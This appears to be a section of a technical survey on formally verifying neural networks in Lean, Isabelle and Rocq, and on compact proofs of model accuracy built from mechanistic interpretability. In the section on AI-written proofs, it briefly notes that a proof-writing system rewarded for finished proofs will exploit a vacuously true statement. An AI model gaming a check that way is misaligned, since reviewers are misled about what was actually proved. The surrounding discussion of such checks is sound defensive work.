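Every proof assistant's kernel can evaluate definitions. Evaluating them there adds nothing to the trusted base, and for the four strips it would be instant. But kernels are much slower than compiled programs. Also, according to Lean's textbook, a natural number whose definition uses the classical axioms may not evaluate to a plain number in the kernel. Compiled code does not have this second problem, because the compiler discards proofs.

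**Compiled code.** Lean's tactic `native_decide` compiles the check, runs it and accepts the answer. The trusted base then includes the compiler, the runtime system and any C code that stands in for a Lean definition. Until early 2026, the kernel called the compiled program, and the theorem listed a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Breitner (2026) announced that the tactic now runs the program first and, if the answer is "true", adds that answer as a separate axiom. For the strips, the axiom would be that this particular check returns "true". Readers can now see each result that the theorem depends on without proof, but the risk is the same, since one wrong result is a false axiom.

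A program outside the proof assistant searches for a **certificate**, and a proved checker inside confirms it. Here the certificate could be the cut points −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The certificate itself adds nothing to the trusted base, but the checker still has to run either in the kernel or as compiled code.

### TorchLean: one network, several kinds of number

George and colleagues built TorchLean so that people can write a network in Lean much as they would in PyTorch. Lean turns the program into a graph, a list of operations in which each one uses only earlier results. Every operation has one definition that works for many kinds of number, so the same graph has several readings:

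- Over the real numbers, it is the function that theorems are about.
- Over intervals or linear bounds, it is a verifier.
- Over `FP32`, each operation computes the exact real result and then rounds it, which suits proofs about rounding error.
- Over `IEEE32Exec`, each operation works on the bits of a float32 number, including infinities, NaN and the two signed zeros.
- Over Lean's own `Float32`, or on a graphics processor, it runs fast.

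In TorchLean, the shape of every array is part of its type. In most frameworks, a programmer can add a list of ten biases along the wrong axis of a 10 × 10 array, and the program still runs and returns plausible numbers. TorchLean requires the programmer to write the intended axis into the program.

#### What is proved and what is assumed

George and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound for the supported operations, and that some linear relaxation rules are sound. They also proved that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, returns the exact derivative over the real numbers. For ReLU, this holds only if no neuron's sum is exactly 0. Their proof that the graph computes the same function as the original program covers only a restricted class of programs so far.

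For rounding, the key theorem links the bit-level model to `FP32`. If x and y are float32 numbers and nothing overflows, then

value of (x ∘ y) in the bit-level model = round(exact x ∘ y)

where ∘ is addition, multiplication or another basic operation. Error bounds proved with the simpler model therefore also hold for the bit-level one.

Nobody has proved that a given processor matches the bit-level model. The kernel cannot check this, because it has no definition of `Float32` addition. George and colleagues make the match a named hypothesis, so a theorem about the deployed network has the form "if this machine's float32 operations agree with the model, then …". The hypothesis must also cover the order of additions. For functions such as exp and tanh, TorchLean either uses its own fixed approximations or imports bounds from an outside library, Arb, without proving them correct.

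#### The experiments

On the 30 digit-classifier queries mentioned earlier, the results and times were:

| Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, intervals | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean, linear relaxation | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean, linear relaxation with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside α-CROWN, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

Importing tuned slopes saved time but produced no more proofs, and George and colleagues suspect that proving more would require tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, or splitting. The outside solver's 13 results count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker has replayed them.

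They also certified a classifier of 8 × 8 digit images, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.02. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 at about 0.03 milliseconds each. This classifier is about the easiest case to certify, because it computes a single weighted sum per class and has no hidden layer. The check may have missed some robust images, because it compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of each rival. For example, suppose the right class scores A = 2 + x and a rival scores B = x, with x between −1 and 1. The margin is always 2, but the check fails because A can be as low as 1 and B as high as 1. Bounding A − B directly would be exact for this classifier.

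TorchLean's bit-level model, `IEEE32Exec`, is practical for checking small calculations but too slow for training. One stage of training a controller searches for states that violate a safety condition. With ten candidate states and one search step, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and found nine violations. TorchLean, using `IEEE32Exec`, took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long, and found seven.

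#### What "Lean-verified" means here

George and colleagues label the first three rows of the table "Lean-verified", but two details they report weaken that label. The replay used Lean's `Float`, which is float64 with ordinary rounding, and it ran in a compiled program.

The program printed "safe" for six queries but did not create a theorem about any of them, so the kernel never checked these results and `#print axioms` has nothing to examine. Only the general theorem about the bounds is proved.

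That theorem also doesn't fully cover the computation, because the interval rule needs exact arithmetic or outward rounding and the replay used neither. The six results are very likely correct, since float64 errors are tiny next to typical margins, but they are no more formally proved than the results of a well-written ordinary verifier. To turn them into theorems, someone would have to redo the bounds in fractions or with TorchLean's outward-rounded float32 intervals, which George and colleagues proved sound.

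The *Verification* chapter of TorchLean's guide sensibly recommends that "verified" always come with a noun. It also warns that some certificate checks recompute the bounds, while others only confirm that the file is consistent. TorchLean has since added a choice of arithmetic. In the examples on the package's page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, programs run on Lean's native `Float32` unless the user asks for a float32 defined in Lean.

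Certificates from α,β-CROWN are checked in a similar way. TorchLean's *Verification Certificates* explains how to save the solver's bounds to a file and check them with a Lean program. The file can mark a neuron as on or off, but the checker described by George and colleagues accepts "on" only if the neuron's interval is already at or above 0. In the example network, the interval for x1 + x2 is −2 to 2, so the checker would reject the case "h1 on". A certificate for this checker has to divide the input region instead, as the four strips do.

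### LeanCert: bounds that end in a theorem

LeanCert, a separate Lean library, does produce a theorem for its demonstration network, which has the same two hidden neurons as the example network, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y), and outputs their sum. The theorem states that for all real x and y within 0.1 of 0.5, the output lies inside an interval that LeanCert computes. A hand calculation puts x − y between −0.2 and 0.2 and x + y between 0.8 and 1.2, so the interval is about 0.8 to 1.4. The true maximum output is 1.2.

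The search happens outside Lean. LeanCert lets a Python program supply settings, such as how many terms of a series to use for the exponential function, and a proved checker does the rest. To see how little a certificate may contain, take the claim e < 3. The number e is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …, and the terms after 1/n! add up to less than 1/(n·n!):

- With n = 1, this gives e < 2 + 1 = 3. That already proves the claim, but a checker that only knows "at most" would fail here.
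- With n = 2, it gives e < 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, which leaves plenty of room.

So the whole certificate can be the number 2.

LeanCert runs its checkers with `native_decide`, so its theorems depend on compiled code. It calculates with exact rational endpoints instead of native floats, which avoids the rounding problem in TorchLean's replay. Its page lists support for ReLU, sigmoid, attention and layer normalization, with both interval and DeepPoly-style bounds. None of this comes with competition results, so it is hard to tell how large a network LeanCert can handle.

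### A theorem that is true and useless

Lean proofs give weaker guarantees as they get closer to the running program. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book, includes a theorem about float32 rounding in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The theorem assumes the standard model of rounding and holds for any order of additions. It guarantees that rounding changes a score by at most 5,100, but the change measured in a real run was about 0.000016.

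The worst case can be reconstructed from the theorem's only assumption about the weights, which is that none exceeds 0.6 in size. With 784 pixels of at most 1, a neuron in the first layer could reach 784 × 0.6, or about 470. After two more layers of 512 inputs each, a score could reach about 44 million, and rounding about 1,800 additions with a relative error of 2^−24 each gives an error near 5,000. Trained networks do not reach this worst case. Toby Murray's Rocq theory gets usable limits by using spectral norms, on networks trained to keep those norms small.

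The book also narrows the gap between the proofs and the program on the graphics processor by generating the program text from the same data structure that the theorems describe. We still have to trust the small piece of code that prints the text, the compiler, and float32 arithmetic.

### Networks in Isabelle and Rocq

Brucker and Stell (2025), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, define networks in Isabelle in two ways, prove that the definitions agree, and import trained models from TensorFlow.js. One definition treats a network as a sequence of layers. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, report that Brucker and Stell found this easier to verify than a graph in earlier work. Each imported network needs its own proof that the import was correct.

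Aleksandrov and Völlinger take the case-splitting view of a network and make it a definition in Rocq. A piecewise affine function is a list of regions, each with its own matrix and constants, plus a proof that overlapping regions agree. ReLU has two regions, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, which overlap at 0, where both give 0. Two proved operations build up the rest:

1. Putting neurons side by side combines every region of one with every region of the other. The example network's hidden layer gets 2 × 2 = 4 regions.
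2. Feeding one layer into the next rewrites the second layer's conditions in terms of the first layer's inputs.

The result is a single function equal to the whole network, and `lra` could then prove bounds on each region. The construction uses real numbers instead of floating point to allow reasoning about gradients. It is a proof of concept because it lists every region, including the empty ones.

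They also point out that their theorem guarantees only that the function and the network agree at every input that lies in some region. It would hold even if there were no regions, so users also need to prove that the regions cover every input.

### Vehicle's exports

Vehicle takes the opposite approach and leaves the network outside. The proof assistant receives only the property that a solver has proved, and people use it to reason about the larger system, such as the car and its road. Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes what each system gets (an ITP, or interactive theorem prover, is a proof assistant):

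| Proof assistant | The network | The solver's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | An unspecified function | A macro asks Vehicle whether the stored result is still valid |
| Rocq | An unspecified function | An axiom, or a lemma that Rocq accepts if the stored file fingerprints still match |
| Isabelle | A fixed but unknown function | An assumption that every later theorem carries |

In all three, users cannot evaluate the network inside the proof assistant, and the trusted base includes the solver and any rounding errors it makes. Isabelle's version makes this most explicit, since the assumption stays visible in every theorem, but it has no automatic check that the network file is unchanged. Agda has such a check but may skip it, because it only reruns the macro when the generated file changes, so it could miss a network retrained during a session.

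A solver result assumed as an axiom may be false. The consequences are limited if some other function has the claimed property, because the proof then applies to a car with a different network. If no function could have the property, the axiom is a contradiction, and any statement follows from it in Rocq.

### Is the universal approximation proof constructive?

Universal approximation is the theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired. Bryant and colleagues proved it in Isabelle for sigmoid-like activation functions, in about 1,350 lines. They describe the proof as constructive, with "executable witnesses".

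The network itself is explicit. Lay out evenly spaced points x_0, x_1, … up to the end of the interval from a to b, and use

f(a)·σ(w(x − x_0)) + Σ (f(x_k) − f(x_(k−1)))·σ(w(x − x_k)), with k from 2 to N + 1

For large w, each σ is nearly a step from 0 to 1, so term k adds the change in f between two neighboring points. Anyone who knows N and w can write down every weight.

The theorem, however, only states that suitable N and w exist, and in Isabelle's classical logic that gives no way to compute them. In the proof, N depends on a distance δ such that f changes by less than a chosen amount η whenever x moves by less than δ. The proof gets δ from the continuity of f, which guarantees that δ exists but doesn't give its value.

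The recipe works if the user knows how fast f can change. Bryant and colleagues go through an example on paper, a wavy function on the interval from 0 to 1 with a target error of 0.01. Its slope is at most about 6.855, which gives δ ≈ 0.000289, N = 6,925 and w ≈ 61,237. The recipe is therefore constructive once δ is given, but the Isabelle theorem is not. A version of the theorem that took the slope limit as a hypothesis and gave formulas for N and w in its conclusion could be called constructive. Either version would cover networks that someone could build, not one produced by training.

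### When AI writes the proof

AI systems now write formal proofs, and the kernel checks them, so nobody has to read them line by line. Reviewers instead check the parts that the kernel takes as given. The *LeanCert* page in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists seven projects that use the library, one of which is an autoformalization (a machine translation of mathematics into checked proofs).

Suppose a network has whole-number scores, and its margin is defined in Lean as the difference between two of them, A − B, using natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. "The margin is at least 0" is then true of every network, and a system rewarded for finished proofs will find the one-line proof. If the margin is defined with integers instead, the statement is true only when A is at least B.

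A theorem's statement needs checking even when the proof assistant accepts the proof. LeanCert's robustness theorem covers output number i whenever i is below both the number of outputs and the length of the bias list. Its network has one output and one bias, so the theorem covers the only output. With an empty bias list, the theorem would cover no outputs, and Lean would still accept the proof. Hypotheses also need checking, because `#print axioms` doesn't list them. For example, the rounding theorem with the 5,100 limit uses only the three standard axioms, but its hypotheses contain the whole model of float32.

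Lean ignores comments, so a comment can misdescribe a network without affecting the theorem. A comment in LeanCert's example gives the network's output as 2x, but that holds only if x ≥ y, and otherwise the output is x + y. A reviewer who read only the comment would approve a different function from the one in the theorem. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* addresses this risk with numerical tests of the formulas printed in its text.

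**Axioms.** The book also runs 49 of its theorems through Comparator, a tool that has the kernel check them in a separate process and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. This matters because `#print axioms` runs inside the same software that accepted the proof. The independent checker nanoda checks Mathlib daily. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, noticed an extra axiom on that check's permitted list. The axiom only states "True", and the check would still have caught a proof by `native_decide`.

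Some tests take only minutes and catch many errors. A reviewer can prove that at least one input satisfies the hypotheses. They can evaluate the formal network in fractions at a few points and compare the results with those of the running network; for the example network, (0.5, −1) should give 2. They can also ask the same AI system to prove something false, such as m ≥ 1.6 on the square. If it succeeds, a definition, an axiom or the kernel is broken.

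## Prove accuracy over all inputs from an explanation of the network

Almost every guarantee so far covers a region around one input, such as all images within a small distance of a given picture. A guarantee of accuracy covers every input the network might receive, weighted by how often each one occurs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound b on this accuracy. If there are finitely many inputs, running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this brute-force method is usually far too slow. Gross and colleagues use an explanation of how the particular network works to construct a compact proof, which takes much less computation.

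Researchers in mechanistic interpretability produce such explanations by trying to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. They usually test an explanation by switching off the parts of the network it leaves out and checking whether the behavior stays the same on sample inputs. A compact proof is a harder test because it has to assume that the unexplained parts harm accuracy as much as they possibly could.

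### A program and a theorem about it

The proofs have two components:

- C is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is a proof that, for every network of the given shape, this number is at most the network's true accuracy.

Running C on one network gives the bound b. Q is short and applies to every network of that shape, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of steps C takes. If C always returns 0, Q is trivial and the bound is vacuous. If C runs the network on every input, the bound is exact and the proof is as long as it can reasonably be.

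The example network has a very short proof of this kind. Its margin is m = 3.5 − h1 − h2, where h1 and h2 are ReLUs of weighted sums, so their graphs bend only upwards. Because both are subtracted, the graph of m bends only downwards, and its lowest value on the square is at a corner. C can therefore check that both neurons have negative weights in the margin, compute m at the four corners, and return 1 if all four values are positive and 0 otherwise. The corner margins are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so C returns 1. In real arithmetic, class A has the higher score everywhere on the square, whatever the distribution of inputs.

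C has to check the signs of the weights because Q must hold for every network of this shape. If a weight were positive, the lowest margin could be inside the square, so the margins at the corners would not give a lower bound for the whole square.

### A network that picks the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The 64^4 possible sequences, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check by brute force. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992.

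The network produces its answer at the last position, where it divides its attention among the four numbers in shares that add up to 1. Each number then adds to the 64 output scores in proportion to its share, and the last number also adds a little directly. Apart from small effects of position, three tables with 64 × 64 entries describe everything the network does. The attention table gives the raw attention for each pair of last number and attended number, the copying table gives what an attended number adds to each score, and the direct table gives what the last number adds directly.

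The networks all work in much the same way. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. An attended number mainly raises its own score, on average by about 22 more than it raises the other numbers' scores. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Position has a negligible effect. When Gross and colleagues removed it from the attention calculation, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

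In the sequence 20, 53, 52, 8, the number 53 gets about 77% of the attention and 52 gets nearly all the rest, so the score of 53 is higher than the score of 52 by roughly 0.77 × 22 − 0.23 × 22, or about 12.

### Check three numbers instead of four

The proof has to use the fact that the largest number always draws some attention. A shorter proof could use only the fact that a weighted average is never below its smallest term, but it would have to assume the worst case, in which all the attention goes to the most harmful number. A network that ignores the largest number gets the answer wrong, so the shorter proof gives an accuracy bound of 0%.

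Consider the sequence 20, 53, 31, 8 and one wrong answer, and ignore position for now. Let v(t) be what the number t would add to the margin of 53 over the wrong answer if it had all the attention. Let d be the direct contribution of the last number, 8, and let e^a(t) be the attention that t draws before the network scales the shares to add up to 1. Multiplying the margin by the total attention, which is positive, shows that the margin is positive exactly when

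c(20) + c(53) + c(31) + c(8) > 0, where c(t) = (v(t) + d) · e^a(t)

This sum is the average of two others:

1. c(20) + c(53) + c(20) + c(8), for the sequence 20, 53, 20, 8.
2. c(31) + c(53) + c(31) + c(8), for the sequence 31, 53, 31, 8.

If the network answers 53 on both of these sequences, both sums are positive, so their average is positive too and the network is right on the original sequence. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version that accounts for position by assuming the worst order of the numbers and the worst positional contribution.

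It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. With up to three copies of the other number, this leaves at most about a million cases. C also computes the tables only once instead of running the whole network for each case. It proves an average accuracy of 0.953 in about 2^25 operations, against 2^47 for brute force. The missing 4.6 points are mostly sequences that the network gets right but C cannot prove correct.

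The number of cases in the proof hardly grows with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. The same proof strategy gave an accuracy bound of 0.884 in under two minutes.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The proof with three numbers is cubic, meaning its length grows with the cube of the number of possible values. For the length to grow more slowly, C can't go through every combination of three numbers and has to make cruder assumptions.

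One of these concerns the third number. C sets a gap, say 3, and treats all numbers at least 3 below the largest as a single number with the worst effect of any of them. If the largest number is 53, it counts sequences that also contain 51 or 52 as wrong.

Minimizing a sum piece by piece can also loosen the bound. Suppose C must bound f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below without trying every combination of x, y and z. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. If f is close to y, g is close to −y, and y runs from 0 to 10, the sum is always near 0 but the separate minima add up to about −10. Gross and colleagues first average f over x, which leaves a function of y alone, then subtract that average from f and add it to g. The large terms then cancel before C minimizes either function.

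C can also avoid computing the full attention table. The table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly the product of one factor for its row and one for its column. Subtracting the rank-one part leaves a table of small errors, and C needs only a bound on their size.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks. The last column is their measure of how much of the network's behavior the proof leaves unexplained, meaning that C has to look it up instead of deriving it from the explanation.

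| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Rank-one attention table | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Rank-one attention table, errors limited by spectral norms | 2^22 | 0.284 | 2^12 |
| Simplified direct table, errors limited by spectral norms | 2^21 | 0.0000034 | 2^13 |
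| Attention matrices never multiplied out | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The bound of 0.0000034 amounts to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, presumably ones that repeat a single number four times. The last five proofs take no less computation than the plain sub-cubic one at this size. For some of them, the computation would grow more slowly for parts of a larger network, but all five still require computing the full copying table, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation.

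### Small errors that add up to a large bound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues split off the main patterns, the leftover table is also a product of four matrices, which look like noise. In the network they studied most closely, entries in the same row of the leftover table differ by at most 1.85. By comparison, moving up by one number raises the raw attention by about 7, so the leftover is too small to matter much.

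Seeing this takes the full multiplication, which the shortest proofs have to avoid. The cheaper methods all give a true limit on the same difference:

| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply out part of the product, then add up the worst effect of each row | 5.67 |
| Multiply everything out, then use the spectral norm | 10.7 |
| Multiply the four spectral norms | 43 |
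| Add up the worst effect of each row, with no matrix multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply the square roots of the four sums of squared entries | 2,732 |

With a limit of 43, the proof cannot rule out that the network attends more to a number than to one six places higher. With a limit of 97, the uncertainty is about 14 places, and a limit of 2,732 is several times the attention difference between 0 and 63. The limits are too high because they allow for noise that lines up in the worst way from one matrix to the next, which hardly ever happens. The product of layer norms overstates a Lipschitz constant for the same reason.

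But knowing that errors hardly ever build up does not prove that they stay small, and Gross and colleagues call these compounding errors a key obstacle to compact proofs. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the only proof that they stay small may be a long calculation, and the problem gets worse with every added layer.

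### Proof length as a measure of understanding

An explanation that captures what a network does should lead to a short proof with a good bound. Gross and colleagues propose grading explanations this way, and their data partly support the idea. Proofs that leave fewer dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter. Proofs that replace the attention table with its rank-one pattern are equally long, but their bounds tend to be better for networks whose table is closer to that pattern. The correlation is moderate. Even in the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

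Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. More understanding allows a shorter proof, which discards more detail. A bound is therefore informative about an explanation only in comparison with other proofs of similar length.

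### The parts that no machine has checked

Gross and colleagues call their proofs computer-assisted, but these are not finished theorems in a proof assistant. The paper gives Q as ordinary written mathematics and only sketches the proof of the main theorem for the sub-cubic proofs. It omits the record of C's steps, which would be the longest part of a complete proof. To get a Lean theorem, one could prove Q in Lean and evaluate C with one of the methods from the previous section, though the cubic proof's 2^25 operations, about 34 million, would be a lot of work for the kernel.

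Rounding is another gap. Q is about real numbers, whereas C ran in floating-point arithmetic and returned a floating-point b. To get a guarantee for the network as it runs, someone would have to prove two more limits:

1. The value of C in exact arithmetic differs from the computed b by less than ε.
2. The accuracy of the real-arithmetic network differs from that of the floating-point network by less than ε′.

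The accuracy of the running network is then at least b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to handle both steps and leave them to future work. Their expectation seems reasonable for a network this small, since rounding changes the accuracy only if it changes the answer on some sequence, and each sequence counts for just 0.00000006. But nobody has carried out these steps, so 0.953 is less well established than a theorem that a kernel has accepted.

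### Two explanations of the same network

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations. The input is two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the correct output is the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had published different accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and put together a third account.

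According to the new account, the network's scores depend only on how a candidate answer relates to the correct one, and not on which two permutations came in. If that were exactly true, a network that is right on one pair of inputs would be right on all 14,400. Trained networks match the account only approximately, so the proof takes a detour:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
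2. Run it on one pair of inputs, which gives its margin for every pair.
3. For each pair, compute an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those pairs the real network must also be right.

C takes the explanation as data and must return a true bound even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation produces an idealized network that is far from the real one, so the count drops to 0.

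Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all of them almost perfectly accurate. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average lower bound on accuracy was 50.4%, but the bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as a missing group of neurons, and excluding those networks raised the average to 91.7%. The earlier account that the researchers could formalize describes neurons as constant on certain subsets of the permutations, and a proof based on it gave a bound of 0% for every network.

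Wu and colleagues don't think this refutes the earlier account. A good bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues also ignore rounding errors.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the same disagreement and ask how to choose between explanations in general. They judge four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and conclude that compact proofs are promising because they account for many of these criteria. Their assessment is not independent, since Jaburi also worked on the permutation study.

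### Neurons that add up rectangles

The largest-of-four network has no ReLU neurons, so its proof doesn't have to handle them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning that it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box and checked its behavior by trying all inputs.

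Yip and colleagues found that the neurons carry out a numerical integration. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a fixed frequency k, the exact integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its contribution is the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The sum over the neurons approximates the integral.

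The proof then needs a bound on the error of this approximation. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2 and apply the integral argument to the second part. The curve's slope there is at most 2, so a rectangle of width w centered on its neuron's angle is off by at most w²/2. C adds these bounds over all the neurons, and the total holds for every a, b and c. A further term covers the small mismatch between each neuron's input and output angles.

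For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved limits on the relative error were 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues count any limit below 1 as non-vacuous, but in their tests on other networks, a naive method that ignores the integral gave about 0.85, so 0.70 is not much of an improvement. Their method did better on those networks, with a median limit of 0.40. All these limits apply to the error of one part of the network, and they do not prove how often the network adds correctly.

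### Circuits that provably match the network

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly performs some task. To test one, researchers fix all the other components to constants such as 0 and compare the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. The outputs can match on the samples but differ on other inputs. In the example network, neuron h1 outputs 0 at (0.5, −1), (0, −1) and (−0.5, 0.25), so a circuit without h1 matches the full network exactly at those points. At (1, 1), however, the circuit's margin is 3.5 and the full network's is 1.5.

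In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier instead of samples. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the network's and the circuit's scores differ by at most δ for every input in a region. They start from the full network and try removing one component at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier can still prove this bound.

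They compared this with the same search based on samples, on small image classifiers:

| Images | Circuits from samples that match on the whole region | Size, samples | Size, proved | Time, samples | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
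| Runway camera (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits match by construction. The interesting results are that the circuits from samples often fail and that the proved ones are only slightly larger. Finding the proved circuits takes thousands of times as long as finding circuits from samples.

Fixing the other components to 0 is questionable because the network may never produce that combination of values. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove a version in which those components can take any values they reach across a region of inputs. Their circuits can still be larger than necessary. The effects of two components can cancel, so removing both may preserve the match even when removing any single component breaks it. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which a search that removes one component at a time avoids this problem.

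These guarantees are local too, since they cover regions around chosen images. But they add a proved link between the explanation and the network, which a compact proof also needs.

### Attempts on language models

Researchers have had to write each compact proof by hand for its own network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way around this, based on a crosscoder, which is a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of many layers from one shared list of features. A single recipe would then turn any crosscoder into a proof. It limits the distance between the real activity and the rebuilt activity, one layer at a time:

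distance after the layer ≤ K × (distance before the layer) + new error

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, so errors compound here too. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bound is non-vacuous within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model.

The new error arises largely because several features act on the same neuron, and the recipe keeps only the strongest one. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 80%, while the error in rebuilding the activity grew by 20%. The penalty made the proof's assumption more accurate, but not enough to give a bound for the full model.

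*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar difficulty at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Solvers could not handle circuits extracted from the ordinary network, because attention multiplies long lists of numbers together. The researchers got a checkable result only after removing a step called normalization and replacing the attention in the circuit with a restricted program. They conclude that "we must build the object we can verify." One of their circuits matched the network on all the data used to find it but failed on a single new input.

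### Is a proof worth the trouble?

The strongest objection to compact proofs is that they have worked only on toy problems, where the network has one layer, the task has an exact right answer, and someone can list every input. A language model has none of these properties, and nobody can write down the distribution of what people will type into it. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the simplest setting in which the question made sense. They argue that scaling up the proofs is hard because understanding large networks is hard, and that a bad bound indicates a gap in the explanation. The results on permutations partly support this, since many of the networks with vacuous bounds did turn out to work differently from the explanation. But worst-case assumptions can ruin a bound even when the explanation is good, as the leftover matrices show.

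Testing a network on random sequences takes much less compute than a proof and can give a higher bound on its average accuracy. If the network answers 10,000 random sequences correctly, its accuracy is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, compared with a proved bound of 0.70. However, C establishes which groups of sequences the network is sure to get right, which sampling cannot do. Someone who later expects a different mix of inputs can reweight the groups without rerunning anything, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the inputs from within those groups.

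Gross and colleagues suggest that it may be better to estimate typical behavior than to bound the worst case. They point to a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. If 100 unexplained errors each add or subtract 1, they add up to 100 in the worst case, but typically to about 10 if they are unrelated. An estimate like this would have correctly treated the leftover matrices as harmless noise.

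Such an estimate may well be enough to judge whether an explanation is good. It would also have to beat random sampling, and it seems most likely to do so for failures too rare to appear in a sample. It cannot replace a proof when someone has designed the network to mislead, as Murray did with large biases, because the errors may then be far from typical.
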